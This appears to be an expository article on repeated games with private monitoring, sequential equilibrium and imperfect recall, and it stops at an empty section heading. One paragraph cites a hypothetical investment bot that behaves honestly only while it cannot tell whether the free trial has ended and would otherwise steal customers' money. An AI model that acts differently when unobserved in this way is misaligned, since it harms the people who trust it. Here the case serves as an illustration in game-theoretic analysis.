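# Sequential equilibrium and finite-recall strategies in repeated games with private monitoring

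## The game, sequential equilibrium and finite recall

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice again and again, and can base what they do now on what happened before. Game theorists use repeated games to explain how self-interested parties cooperate without a contract. Each gives up a quick gain because the others would respond to it later, which requires the others to notice it. In a repeated game with private monitoring, each player gets her own noisy signal of what the others did, and nobody sees anyone else's signal. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, lists as applications collusion between firms that can cut prices in secret, trade in goods of uncertain quality, and errors of observation. He attributes the mathematical difficulty of these games to the players' lack of common information.

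Sequential equilibrium is the usual standard of rational play in such a game. It requires each player to act optimally, given beliefs that she updates by Bayes' rule from everything she has seen. A finite-recall strategy uses only the last few observations. The two may conflict, because a finite-recall strategy ignores old signals that Bayes' rule treats as evidence. Whether they do depends on the game, the signals, and the definition of "finite recall", which is not fully settled.

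### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The workhorse of the field is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, here with the numbers that Phelan and Skrzypacz chose for an example in *Recall and private monitoring* (2015). In every round two partners each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each then privately sees an outcome, good (G) or bad (B). The chance of each pair of outcomes depends on how many of the two cooperated:

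| Cooperators | Both see G | Only player 1 sees G | Only player 2 sees G | Both see B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.855625 | 0.024375 | 0.024375 | 0.095625 |
| 1 | 0.428125 | 0.024375 | 0.024375 | 0.523125 |
| 0 | 0.285625 | 0.024375 | 0.024375 | 0.665625 |

These numbers could describe a joint project that succeeds with probability 0.9 if both partners cooperate, 0.45 if one does and 0.3 if neither does. Each partner independently misreads the result with probability 0.025. The two middle columns are constant because the partners' signals differ only when exactly one partner misreads the result, which is equally likely whether the project succeeds or fails.

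A player's payoff depends only on her own action and her own outcome. Cooperating brings her 0.75 with a good outcome and −1 with a bad one; defecting brings 1.4 and 0. This is the usual assumption. As Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, point out, the private signal is all that a player observes about the others, so her payoff must not give away anything further. Averaging over the outcomes yields her expected payoff in one round:

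| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **She cooperates** | 0.540 | −0.208 |
| **She defects** | 0.634 | 0.434 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma because defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the partner does, yet both players get more when both cooperate (0.540) than when both defect (0.434).

Players discount the future. If a player earns $u_0, u_1, u_2, \dots$ in successive rounds, her payoff for the whole game is

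$$(1-\beta)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^{t}u_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. The factor $1-\beta$ in front only puts the total on the same scale as a single round's payoff. In the example $\beta$ is 0.9116. One can read it as patience, or as the chance that the partnership survives to another round, in which case it lasts a little over eleven rounds on average.

Cooperation would be easy to sustain with these numbers if the partners could see each other's actions. Suppose each threatens to defect forever after a single defection. A defector gains about 0.094 once and then loses 0.106 in every later round, so the threat deters defection whenever $\beta$ is above roughly 0.47. The actual discount factor is nearly twice that. Any difficulty in sustaining cooperation therefore comes from the players' limited ability to observe each other's actions.

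### What the players see

Monitoring is what players observe of past play. Under perfect monitoring, they see the actions themselves. Under public monitoring, they all see the same noisy signal; in the example, both partners would read the project's result in one shared report. Under private monitoring, each player sees a separate noisy signal, as in the table.

Mailath and Morris study private monitoring that is "almost public", meaning that players very probably see matching signals. Their definition requires a high chance of a match after each particular signal, which is stricter than requiring a high chance overall. In the example, the partners' signals match about 95 per cent of the time in every row, but the chance of a match depends on the signal. If both partners cooperated and player 1 saw G, player 2 also saw G with probability 0.972. If player 1 saw B, the probability that player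 2 also saw B is only 0.797. Bad results are rare when both cooperate, so a misreading is a serious alternative explanation for player 1's B.

Every entry in the signal table is positive, so every combination of signals has positive probability whatever the players do. This property is called full support. Because of it, a player can't tell for certain from a good or bad outcome whether his partner cooperated or defected.

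### Private histories and automata

A player's private history is the list of her own past actions and signals. Each round adds one of four pairs (C or D, then G or B), so there are $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, possible private histories after ten rounds, and the number grows without limit as the game continues. A strategy assigns an action to every private history, including those in which the player herself has departed from the strategy. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action instead.

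Nobody can write such a list down, so theorists describe strategies as automata. An automaton has a set of private states, an action for each state, a rule that gives the next state after each observation, and a starting state. Every strategy can be described this way, because each private history can be its own state, but requiring finitely many states restricts the set of strategies.

Two simple examples are automata with two states, R, in which the player cooperates, and P, in which she defects. In the copying strategy, the private-signal version of tit-for-tat, she moves to R after any good signal and to P after any bad one. In grim trigger, she starts in R and stays there as long as she cooperates and sees a good signal. Otherwise she moves to P and never leaves.

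Describing player 2's strategy by states also simplifies player 1's beliefs. Player 2's play from now on depends only on his current state, so player 1 needs to consider only how likely player 2 is to be in each state, rather than every history he might have had. The number of states stays fixed while the number of possible histories grows without bound. Phelan and Skrzypacz (2012), in *Beliefs and Private Monitoring*, build their method on this observation, which they credit to earlier work by Mailath and Morris.

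Let $m(\omega)$ be the probability that player 1 gives to player 2 being in state $\omega$, where he takes the action $f(\omega)$. She now takes action $a$ and sees signal $y$. For each state $\omega$, let $S(\omega,\omega')$ be the set of signals that would move player 2 from $\omega$ to $\omega'$. Bayes' rule gives her new belief that he is in $\omega'$:

$$m'(\omega')=\frac{\sum_{\omega} m(\omega)\sum_{y_2\in S(\omega,\omega')}P(y,y_2\mid a,f(\omega))}{\sum_{\omega} m(\omega)\sum_{y_2}P(y,y_2\mid a,f(\omega))}.$$

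The denominator is the probability of the signal she saw. The numerator is the probability that she saw that signal and player 2 ended up in $\omega'$. The formula depends on the action she took but not on her strategy, so it applies whether she has followed her plan or just deviated from it.

Take the copying strategy, with $m$ now standing for the probability that player 2 is in R. If player 1 cooperates and sees G, he is in R next round exactly when he saw G as well, so

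$$m'=\frac{0.855625\,m+0.428125\,(1-m)}{0.88\,m+0.4525\,(1-m)}.$$

If she began certain that he was cooperating ($m=1$), her belief moves to 0.972. Had she seen B, it would have moved to 0.203.

### Sequential equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to another strategy before the game begins. This condition places little restriction on behavior in situations that the strategies never produce, so the equilibrium can depend on plans that a player would not want to carry out if she had to. With perfect monitoring, the standard solution is subgame perfection, which requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every history onward. With public monitoring, perfect public equilibrium imposes the same requirement after every public record.

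Neither repair works with private signals, because both restart the game from a point that all players know they have reached, and no such point exists after one round of private signals. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) gives the lack of a private-monitoring counterpart to these repairs as the reason the literature turns to sequential equilibrium. In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) also choose the solution concept to fit the type of monitoring, and use sequential equilibrium when monitoring is private.

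Kreps and Wilson (1982) introduced sequential equilibrium for games in general in *Sequential Equilibria*. The concept applies to a pair consisting of strategies and beliefs. The beliefs are what each player thinks has happened at every point where she may have to act. In a repeated game with private monitoring, those points are her private histories. The pair must satisfy two conditions.

Sequential rationality is the requirement that every decision be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game. Write $\mu_1(h_2\mid h_1)$ for the probability that player 1, after her private history $h_1$, gives to player 2 having had the history $h_2$, and $V_1$ for her expected payoff from then on. Then for every $h_1$ and every alternative strategy $\sigma_1'$,

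$$\sum_{h_2}\mu_1(h_2\mid h_1)\,V_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2\mid h_1,h_2)\;\ge\;\sum_{h_2}\mu_1(h_2\mid h_1)\,V_1(\sigma_1',\sigma_2\mid h_1,h_2),$$

and the same holds for player 2. The words "every alternative strategy" will matter a good deal below. They cover strategies of any length of memory and any complexity.

Consistency restricts the beliefs. Kreps and Ramey (1987) explain in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* that beliefs along the path of play come from the strategies and Bayes' rule. Off the path, Bayes' rule can fail because it divides by the probability of what the player saw, which may be zero. We therefore suppose that players make small mistakes, so that every action has positive probability everywhere and Bayes' rule works at every history. Beliefs are consistent if they are the limit of the beliefs computed this way as the probabilities of mistakes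 go to zero.

Kreps and Wilson defined sequential equilibrium for finite games, but the repeated games considered here are infinite. In *Repeated Coordination with Private Learning*, Basu, Chatterjee and colleagues (2018) extend the definition to an infinitely repeated game with private signals. They justify this by noting that each player has only countably many decision points, with finitely many possibilities to consider at each. The partnership game also has this property.

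Checking the definition directly would require considering infinitely many alternative strategies and infinitely many histories. The one-shot deviation principle reduces the set of strategies to check, since it suffices that no player gains, after any history, by changing her action once and then returning to her strategy. The number of histories remains a difficulty particular to private monitoring, because each history comes with its own belief. The game after round ten also cannot be treated as a copy of the game at round one, because the players no longer share a starting point. Each now has a private history correlated with the other's, and Phelan and Skrzypacz note, following Kandori, that this correlation grows more complicated over time.

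### What full support settles

In the partnership game, the consistency test does not restrict beliefs beyond Bayes' rule. Suppose player 1 cooperated and saw B, then cooperated again, against her own plan, and saw G. To find her belief about player 2's history, Bayes' rule compares the probabilities of all the histories he could have had alongside hers. The probabilities with which her own strategy chose her actions appear in every term, so they cancel. Each term is then a product, over the rounds, of the probability that his strategy chose his action and the probability of the pair of signals. The denominator is positive because player 2 always takes some action and every pair of signals can follow it. Adding small mistakes to the strategies and letting them vanish gives the same belief, so there is exactly one consistent belief after each private history.

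Player 1 can always attribute what she saw to bad luck, either her own or player 2's, so she assigns probability zero to player 2 having deviated from his strategy.

It follows that every Nash equilibrium outcome is also a sequential equilibrium outcome. Suppose the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and consider player 1. As long as she follows her strategy, every private history she can reach has positive probability. If her strategy were not optimal after one of these histories, she could improve it there and raise her payoff from the start, which a Nash equilibrium rules out. Her strategy can therefore be suboptimal only after histories in which she has departed from it. At those histories, let her instead play a best reply to the belief that Bayes' rule gives her. A best reply exists because she has finitely many actions and discounts the future. This does not change play, since she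 never departs from her strategy. It also changes nothing for player 2, who is sure after each of his own histories that she has not departed. Changing player 2's strategy in the same way gives a sequential equilibrium with the same outcome as the original Nash equilibrium.

The argument depends heavily on players being unable to see each other's deviations. In the game of Basu and colleagues, signals are private but actions are public, so a player may see her opponent do something his strategy never prescribes, and Bayes' rule does not tell her what to infer about his signals. They can still turn any Nash equilibrium into a sequential one with the same outcome, but they need a construction specific to their game. After a deviation, both players stop investing permanently, and neither wants to resume alone. A player who sees an unexpected action infers what she would have inferred from the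 expected one.

With full support, every Nash equilibrium outcome is therefore also a sequential equilibrium outcome, but a Nash equilibrium strategy profile may not be a sequential equilibrium. Mailath (2005), in a talk titled *Repeated Games*, gave an example with almost-public signals in which grim trigger is a Nash equilibrium but never a sequential equilibrium. Grim trigger fails when a player sees a bad signal, should defect, cooperates by mistake, and then sees repeated good signals. Each good signal makes it more likely that her partner is still cooperating, until defection is no longer her best action. Some sequential equilibrium has the same outcome as grim trigger, but it prescribes different behavior after that mistake.

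The completed strategy may need a longer memory than the original. Bhaskar and Obara (2000), in *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring*, construct such a completion. They first specify what a player does as long as she has kept to her plan, which is enough to compute everyone's payoffs. They then make her action in all other cases depend on her belief that her partner is still cooperating. She cooperates if this probability is above a threshold, defects if it is below, and randomizes at the threshold. That belief sums up her entire private history. A finite-recall strategy may therefore fail to be a sequential equilibrium even when some sequential equilibrium produces the same behaviour.

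### Three things called finite recall

The literature uses "finite recall", "bounded recall" and "bounded memory" for at least three different things.

Finite recall most often describes a strategy, and that is the sense that matters most here. A strategy has L-recall if the action it prescribes depends only on the last L observations, and possibly on the date. The player herself still remembers her whole history, and in equilibrium she must not be able to gain by using more of it. Phelan and Skrzypacz (2012) look for equilibria among strategies with finitely many states, but explicitly allow a player who deviates to use any strategy.

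Other work puts the memory limit into the rules of the game. Players may choose only strategies with bounded recall, or only automata up to a certain size, and deviations must respect the same limit. The paper *limits of correlation* traces these models to Aumann in 1981, with early work by Neyman, Rubinstein and Ben-Porath on automata and by Lehrer on bounded recall. In these models, memory length is a strategic resource. *Correlation through bounded recall strategies*, for example, studies when two agents with memory of one length can make an observer with memory of another length believe that their moves are independent draws from a distribution the agents choose. Limiting memory in the rules also makes equilibrium easier to achieve, because it removes some deviations. Short-memory strategies that form a Nash equilibrium against all deviations still form one when the rules ban long memories,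 but the reverse can fail. A player who would profit by defecting in round 1,000 cannot do so if her automaton has too few states to count that far, but the equilibrium no longer holds once she may use a larger automaton.

Finally, a player may actually forget information she once had, which game theorists call imperfect recall. She may then be unable to carry out, or even judge, a plan that was best when she made it. Imperfect recall is a property of the player, whatever strategy she uses. Kreps and Wilson's definition of sequential equilibrium assumes that players have perfect recall.

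For strategies that use public signals, Mailath and Morris define bounded recall by requiring the same action after any two histories of the same length that agree in the last L signals. Because the definition compares only histories of the same length, it allows the strategy to depend on the round. A plan that prescribes one action in odd rounds and another in even rounds has finite recall in this sense, even though a player could not tell from any number of recent signals whether the current round is odd. The plan fails the narrower requirement, which Mailath and Morris called bounded memory in earlier work, that the last L signals determine the action regardless of the round. *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring* relies on strategies that depend on the round for its general result.

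Phelan and Skrzypacz use yet another definition, under which an automaton has finite recall if, after some fixed number of rounds, its current state no longer depends on its starting state. The odd-even plan has infinite recall under this definition because its state always depends on the starting state. Below, "finite recall" allows a strategy to depend on the date, and "date-independent" marks the narrower notion that does not.

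Their definition makes it easy to see that an automaton with few states can have a long memory. If every observation sends both states of a two-state automaton to the same next state, as in the copying strategy, the state depends only on the last round. If some observation keeps the two states apart, repeating it keeps them apart for as long as the run lasts. Grim trigger is of this second kind, because cooperating and seeing G leaves R at R and P at P. A single bad signal in round one therefore still decides the action in round 1,000. Phelan and Skrzypacz prove that any automaton with D states has either recall of at most D − 1 rounds or infinite recall.

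A finite-recall strategy can therefore form a sequential equilibrium. The simplest example is permanent defection, which uses no observations. It is a sequential equilibrium of the partnership game because defecting is best in every round against a partner who will always defect, whatever the player believes about the partner's history.

The difficulty is that the copying strategy uses only the last signal, while a player's beliefs also depend on earlier rounds. Suppose both players use it, starting in R, and consider two private histories player 1 could have after two rounds. In the first, she cooperated and saw G both times. In the second, she cooperated and saw B, then defected and saw G. Under the copying strategy she cooperates next in both cases, because the last signal was good, but the probability that player 2 is about to cooperate is 0.972 after the first history and 0.928 after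 the second. If cooperating is her best action at both beliefs, and at every other belief she can reach through a good signal, she loses nothing by ignoring the older signal. Defecting must likewise be her best action at every belief she can reach through a bad signal. Whether both conditions hold depends on the payoffs and the players' patience.

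## A single player who forgets: two decision problems

Sequential equilibrium assumes perfect recall. In 1997, Piccione and Rubinstein introduced two small decision problems that show what goes wrong when a player forgets. Each problem has only one player, so the difficulties come from forgetting alone.

Game theorists describe what a player knows using information sets. An information set is a group of points in the game that the player can't tell apart when she reaches one of them, so her strategy must prescribe the same action at all of them. In the partnership game, each private history of player 1 corresponds to an information set, with one point for each private history player 2 might have. A player has perfect recall if all the points in each of her information sets share the same record of her own actions and observations. Otherwise, she has imperfect recall.

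### The match-nature game

*Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (Halpern and Pass, 2022) uses the match-nature game as its first example. A fair coin sends the player to a left node or a right node, and she sees which. She can stop and get a payoff of 2, or continue. If she continues, she forgets which node she came from and must choose L or R. After the left node, L gives her 3 and R gives her −6. After the right node, L gives her −2 and R gives her 4.

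| At the left node | At the right node | Later choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Continue | R | 3 |
| Continue | Stop | L | 2.5 |
| Stop | Stop | either | 2 |
| Continue | Continue | L | 0.5 |
| Continue | Continue | R | −1 |

The best plan made in advance earns 3, but it is not sequentially rational. Under this plan, the player stops if the coin sends her left, and earns 2. Once she knows she is at the left node, she prefers to continue and then choose L, which would earn her 3. The plan worth 2.5 fails at the right node, where she stops and earns 2 but could earn 4 by continuing and choosing R. No plan is sequentially rational at both nodes, because she would have to choose L after continuing from the left node and R after continuing from the right one, and by then she has forgotten which node she was at.

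With perfect recall, a plan that is best in advance stays best at every point it reaches, because any improvement at that point would also raise the expected payoff from the start. Here, a change that helps at the left node also affects her payoff at the right node. Choosing L later raises her payoff from 2 to 3 if the coin sends her left, but lowers it from 4 to −2 if the coin sends her right. Before the coin toss, the change therefore adds 0.5 to her expected payoff through the left node and subtracts 3 through the right.

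The switch also requires a later self to know what she has forgotten. She would have to choose L if she had switched at the left node and R if she had kept to her plan at the right one, and telling these cases apart amounts to remembering how the coin landed. Even remembering only the plan is informative, because the best plan continues only from the right node. A player who recalls it can infer at the later choice that she came from there.

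If the player also forgets her plan, she can't recover it by working it out afresh when two plans tie. Halpern and Pass change the payoffs after the right node to −6 for L and 3 for R, which makes the two sides mirror images. Two plans are now worth 2.5 each and prescribe opposite later choices. A player who can't recall which one she adopted might sensibly stop at both nodes and take 2.

### The absentminded driver

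A driver leaves a bar at night and must take the second exit from the highway to get home. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with payoff 0. The second has payoff 4. If he passes both, he reaches a hotel, with payoff 1. The two exits look the same to him, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

This is absentmindedness, the kind of imperfect recall in which one information set contains two points on the same path. The driver has forgotten some facts about the game and also cannot tell which decision point he has reached, whereas the match-nature player always knows whether she is making her first or second decision.

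The driver has one thing to choose, the probability $p$ of exiting at a junction. His expected payoff in advance is

$$4p(1-p)+(1-p)^2 = 1+2p-3p^2,$$

which is highest at $p=1/3$, where it equals 4/3. He has to randomize at each junction separately. If he tossed a coin in the bar to decide between always exiting and always driving on, he would never get home, and could expect at most 1.

Now he arrives at a junction, having planned to exit with probability 1/3. The plan takes him to the first junction for certain and to the second with probability 2/3. Scaling these numbers to add up to one gives him a belief of 3/5 that he is at the first junction and 2/5 that he is at the second. If $\alpha$ is his belief in the first, a new exit probability $p$, used from now on, gives him

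$$\alpha(1+2p-3p^2)+(1-\alpha)(1+3p)=1+(3-\alpha)p-3\alpha p^2 .$$

With $\alpha=3/5$, the driver's best choice is $p=2/3$, which gives him an expected payoff of 1.8, against 1.6 from keeping to $p=1/3$. Yet if he had planned on $p=2/3$ from the start, his expected payoff would have been only 1. Reaching a junction doesn't surprise him, since he was certain in the bar that he would, but he still wants to change his plan.

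The driver would not want to revise a planned exit probability of 5/9. Under that plan, he assigns probability 9/13 to being at the first junction, and the formula gives 5/9 as the best choice. But the expected payoff of the plan, calculated in advance, is 32/27, or about 1.19, so a driver who insists on a plan he won't want to revise expects less than he would from the best advance plan.

### Committing in advance or reconsidering

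Halpern and Pass trace the problem to two readings of sequential equilibrium, which give the same equilibria under perfect recall but can differ when recall is imperfect. In the ex ante reading, a player commits to a strategy before the game, and that strategy must be optimal even at points she does not expect to reach. In the interim reading, she reconsiders at each information set and may change her strategy there.

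Their ex ante definition changes both the beliefs and the permitted deviations. It replaces the driver's probability of being at each junction with the probability that he reaches it, given that he reaches any. These probabilities are 1 and 2/3, and they need not add up to one. The definition then compares plans from the point where he first enters the information set. He always enters it at the first junction, so the comparison is the same one he made in the bar, and 1/3 remains best.

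The permitted deviations matter more for the match-nature player. A player who changes her plan at one information set may also change it at a later one only if every point in the later set comes after a point in the earlier one. The final choice does not meet this condition for the left node, because she may also have arrived from the right. At the left node she can therefore compare stopping only with continuing and choosing R, which gives a payoff of −6, so the best plan passes.

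The plan worth 2.5 also survives, by the same reasoning. To rule it out, Halpern and Pass let the player change her actions at several information sets at once. The left and right nodes together precede the final choice, so she may compare whole plans there, and only the plan worth 3 survives. With this change, every finite game has a sequential equilibrium, every sequential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, and the definition agrees with Kreps and Wilson's when players have perfect recall.

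The drawback is that the player at the left node would still prefer 3 to 2, and the definition excludes that preference from the comparison. Excluding it seems right for someone who committed to a strategy in advance or programmed a machine to play for her, but much less so for someone deciding at the node.

For the interim reading, Halpern and Pass build reconsideration into the game. At each node, the player can revise her strategy with a small probability $\varepsilon$. She gets at most one such opportunity and remembers any change, a memory she lacks in the original game. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the driver exits with probability 1/3 at ordinary junctions and 2/3 when he has been able to reconsider. Both choices are part of one optimal strategy for the enlarged game, so they are consistent in that game. An interim equilibrium of the original game would require the two choices to be the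 same, and neither the driver's problem nor the match-nature game has such an equilibrium.

### Separate selves

Another repair is to treat the driver at each decision as a separate decision-maker, who controls only the current action and takes the rest of the plan, including his later actions, as given. Piccione and Rubinstein considered this approach, and Aumann, Hart and Perry defended it as the solution to the driver's paradox.

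The arithmetic supports their argument. Suppose the driver believes he is at the first junction with probability 3/5 and at the second with probability 2/5, and assumes that he will exit with probability 1/3 at any other junction. Exiting now gives him 4 if he is at the second junction and nothing otherwise, so his expected payoff is 8/5. If he drives on from the first junction, he expects 4/3 + 2/3 = 2 from the second. If he drives on from the second, he gets 1. Weighted by his beliefs, the average payoff from driving on is also 8/5. He is therefore indifferent, and exiting with probability 1/3 is as good as any other choice.

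Piccione and Rubinstein replied that it is hard to justify assuming that a person can't change their own future actions. A more practical problem is that separate selves can get stuck with a worse plan. In the match-nature game, no single change improves the plan worth 2.5, because the player should continue at the left node and stop at the right one if she will choose L, and she should choose L if she continues only from the left. But no single change improves the plan of stopping at both nodes either, if she would choose L and R with equal probability afterwards. The one-shot deviation principle therefore fails here.

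A separate-selves equilibrium can fall short of the player's best strategy by any amount. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a player who chooses left or right twice and forgets her first choice before making the second. Choosing left twice pays 1, choosing right twice pays 2, and a mismatch pays nothing. Choosing left twice is a separate-selves equilibrium, and it would remain one even if choosing right twice paid a million.

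With absentmindedness, the approach must also define a deviation. Under a causal reading, the player changes her action at this junction only. Under an evidential reading, a change now is evidence that she acts the same way whenever she is in this position, so it applies to every visit. Tewolde and colleagues compare the two for a driver facing three junctions, who gets 6 for taking the third exit, where he lives, and nothing otherwise. Always exiting is an equilibrium under the causal reading, because driving on once only takes him to the second exit. It is not an equilibrium under the evidential reading, because exiting half the time at every junction would earn 0.75 on average rather than 0. Without absentmindedness, the two readings agree.

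Lambert, Marple and Shoham extended the causal version to information sets that the plan never reaches, and proved that such an equilibrium always exists. Halpern and Pass obtained the same concept from their reconsideration game by letting the player change only her current action and then forget the change.

### Beliefs about strategies

Hillas and Kvasov, in *Backward Induction in Games Without Perfect Recall*, want a definition under which a player can coordinate her own choices. In one of their games, player 1 either takes an outside option worth 2 to him or lets player 2 make two choices, the second without remembering the first. One way of matching her choices gives both players 4, the other gives both 1, and a mismatch gives both 0. If player 2 tests one choice at a time, she may settle on the match worth 1, because changing either choice alone would give her 0. Player 1 then takes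 the outside option. But only player 2 moves in that part of the game, so she could plan both choices together and get 4, which testing them one at a time does not consider.

They therefore let a player deviate at any collection of information sets at once, with beliefs conditional on the player reaching at least one of them. The beliefs are also about strategies instead of positions, because the probability of each position may not be enough to predict what a forgetful opponent will do if he has to move again. His next move can depend on the plan that brought him there.

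This definition and the ex ante one select the same equilibria unless a player is absentminded, in which case they can differ when she reaches an information set that her plan rules out. Halpern and Pass assume that she treats her arrival there as a mistake and expects to follow the plan from then on. As they read Hillas and Kvasov, she instead infers that she must be playing differently, and expects to repeat the unplanned action if she returns to the same information set. It is not obvious which assumption is right, and it probably depends on why she forgets.

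### Choosing to forget

Sometimes a player forgets because using more memory would lower her overall payoff. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, Halpern and Pass (2018) have each player choose a machine to play for her, and the machine's complexity counts against her payoff. The machine's internal states determine which situations she can tell apart, so forgetting is part of her strategy. She can switch to a strategy that needs more memory, but the added complexity also counts against her payoff.

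In their version of the match-nature game, a simple machine stops on the left and answers correctly on the right. A more complex one answers correctly on both sides but lowers the player's payoff by 0.75. Before play begins, the simple machine has an expected payoff of 3, and the complex one 3.5 − 0.75 = 2.75. Once she reaches the left side, the simple machine gives her 2, and the complex one would give her 3 − 0.75 = 2.25. She still wants to switch, but now for the ordinary reason that the extra memory helps only on the left, while in advance she had to count the 0.75 reduction on both sides.

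Halpern and Pass prove that the ex ante and interim equilibria coincide if a change at one state affects costs only on paths that pass through that state, as with a charge for running time. If unused states are also costly, every Nash equilibrium is an ex ante sequential equilibrium.

This approach does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists. In rock-paper-scissors with a small cost for randomizing, each player would rather use a fixed action, but no pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium. The results also depend on how beliefs are formed. If somebody inspects the machine at a random moment, so that beliefs resemble the driver's 3/5 and 2/5, an interim equilibrium can fail to exist even when costs are local.

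### How hard the problems are, and what memory is worth

The driver's payoff is a polynomial in his exit probability. More generally, choosing the best plan under imperfect recall amounts to maximizing a polynomial over probabilities, as Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026). This is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan note in *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) that the problem is NP-hard even without absentmindedness. They enlarge the class of problems that a fast algorithm can solve, starting from a known easy case called A-loss recall. A player with A-loss recall may forget her own actions, but her information sets never mix histories that first differ in a signal (*A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, 2020). The match-nature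 player does not have A-loss recall because she forgets the coin.

Separate-selves equilibria are easier to find than the best plan. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) turns to them because the best plan is so hard to compute, and notes that the best plan is always one of them. In the causal version, they are the points where the first-order conditions for a maximum hold, just as the slope of $1+2p-3p^2$ is zero at $p=1/3$. Tewolde and colleagues tested algorithms on 61 problems, some modelled on AI systems that undergo testing in simulation or must delete private data. A commercial solver failed to find the best plan on all but tiny instances. Regret matching, a method from poker programs that favors actions that would have done better so far, found causal equilibria faster than gradient descent, often by orders of magnitude.

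With several players, a game with imperfect recall may have no Nash equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues describe a penalty taker who must pick a side twice, forgets the first pick, and can score only if the two picks match. Against a goalkeeper who guesses the side, no Nash equilibrium exists if she randomizes separately at each decision. One would exist if she could base both picks on a coin tossed in advance, but she would have to remember the result. Deciding whether a game with imperfect recall has a Nash equilibrium, even an approximate one, is among the hardest problems in a class that computer scientists believe is larger than NP. Causal separate-selves equilibria always exist, and finding an approximate one is about as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game.

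*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) measures the benefit of better memory by dividing a player's payoff with perfect recall by her payoff without it. Perfect recall here restores only what she once knew. For the driver the ratio is 3, since he would get home for certain and earn 4 instead of 4/3. If a player must choose left in the first half of $n$ rounds and right in the second half, and her memory is erased after each round, she succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$, so her ratio is $2^n$. In a one-player problem with neither chance moves nor absentmindedness, the ratio for the best plan is 1, because the player can plan every action in advance.

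When a player faces an opponent, better recall can make that player worse off. Berker and colleagues imagine an investment bot that could steal a customer's money, but not during the free trial, when a theft would only end the game. If the bot can't tell whether the trial is over, it behaves honestly and the customer trusts it. With perfect recall, it would steal as soon as the trial ended, so the customer leaves and both are worse off.

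### A player who keeps only the last few signals

In a repeated game, a player who keeps only her last $L$ signals and knows the date has imperfect recall. Her information sets group together histories of the same length that differ in older signals, much as the match-nature player can't tell left from right at her final choice. She is not absentminded, because two different histories of the same length can't lie on one path. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) makes the general point that absentmindedness can't arise if players know how many actions have been played.

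If she has also forgotten the date, she is in the same position as the driver. With $L=1$, a player who remembers only a good signal may be at the start of round two or, after another good signal, at the start of round three, and the first of these histories is the beginning of the second. The driver's way of forming beliefs has a further problem in an infinitely repeated game, because the probabilities of reaching each round can add up to infinity. It works again if the discount factor is the probability that the game continues for another round.

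Forgetting the date can change which threats a player can credibly make. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (Wittbrodt 2026) studies a negotiation with a deadline in which one side proposes either its own favorite deal or the other side's. With perfect recall, the responder would accept anything in the last period, so the proposer gets her favorite at once. A responder who can't tell the last period from the others may credibly refuse, and if both sides are patient, there is an equilibrium in which he gets his own favorite. Wittbrodt uses a separate-selves equilibrium and finds that the responder behaves as if he had committed in advance to the same acceptance probability in every period.

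A player who uses a finite-recall strategy still remembers everything the strategy doesn't use, so she is in neither position. An example is the copying strategy in the partnership game, at the start of round three. A player who knows the date but remembers only that her last signal was good believes with probability 0.970 that her partner is about to cooperate. This probability is an average over the two histories she can't tell apart, and cooperating has to be best only at that belief. A player who remembers both signals holds one of the two beliefs found earlier, 0.972 or 0.928, and cooperating has to be best at each.

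The player with full memory thus faces the stricter test, but the reasoning is simpler. She can change her action after one history without changing it after another, so an improvement doesn't have the side effects seen in the match-nature problem. Kreps and Wilson's definition and the one-shot deviation principle apply to her without modification.

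## Beliefs about beliefs after two rounds of private signals

A player who remembers everything still can't see her partner's history, so she holds a belief about it for each history of her own. His history determines what he believes about hers, so her belief about what he saw also gives her a belief about what he thinks she saw, another about what he thinks she thinks he saw, and so on without end. This sequence of beliefs is called a belief hierarchy.

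*The Belief Space* (2015), a chapter of a textbook on repeated games by Mertens, Sorin and Zamir, explains why such chains arise. A player's payoff depends on what the others do, and their actions depend on their beliefs, so she needs beliefs about their beliefs. They are in the same position, so she also needs beliefs about what they believe about hers. *Conjectural Online Learning with First-order Beliefs in Asymmetric Information Stochastic Games* (2024) describes the same chain in games with a hidden state, where private information gives each player a separate belief, which leads to infinite hierarchies. The partnership game is small enough to test by hand whether checking a sequential equilibrium with private signals requires computing a whole hierarchy.

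### One round

Suppose both players cooperate in round one. The signal table then gives player 1's first-order beliefs. If she saw B, she assigns probability 0.797 to player 2 having seen B, and if she saw G, she assigns probability 0.972 to his having seen G.

Now take the case in which she saw B and consider what she thinks he believes. With probability 0.797 he also saw B, and then he gives 0.797 to her having seen B. With probability 0.203 he saw G, and then he gives only 0.028 to it. Her second-order belief consists of these two possibilities and their probabilities. On average, she expects him to give

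$$0.797\times 0.797+0.203\times 0.028=0.641$$

to the truth, which is that she saw B. If she had seen G, she would expect him on average to give 0.951 to that.

Averaging once more gives a third-order value of 0.520, down from 0.641. After $n$ steps the value is $0.12+0.88\times 0.769^{\,n}$, which approaches 0.12, the prior probability of a bad signal, as $n$ grows. Player 1's own signal therefore has less effect on these averages at higher orders.

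### A second round

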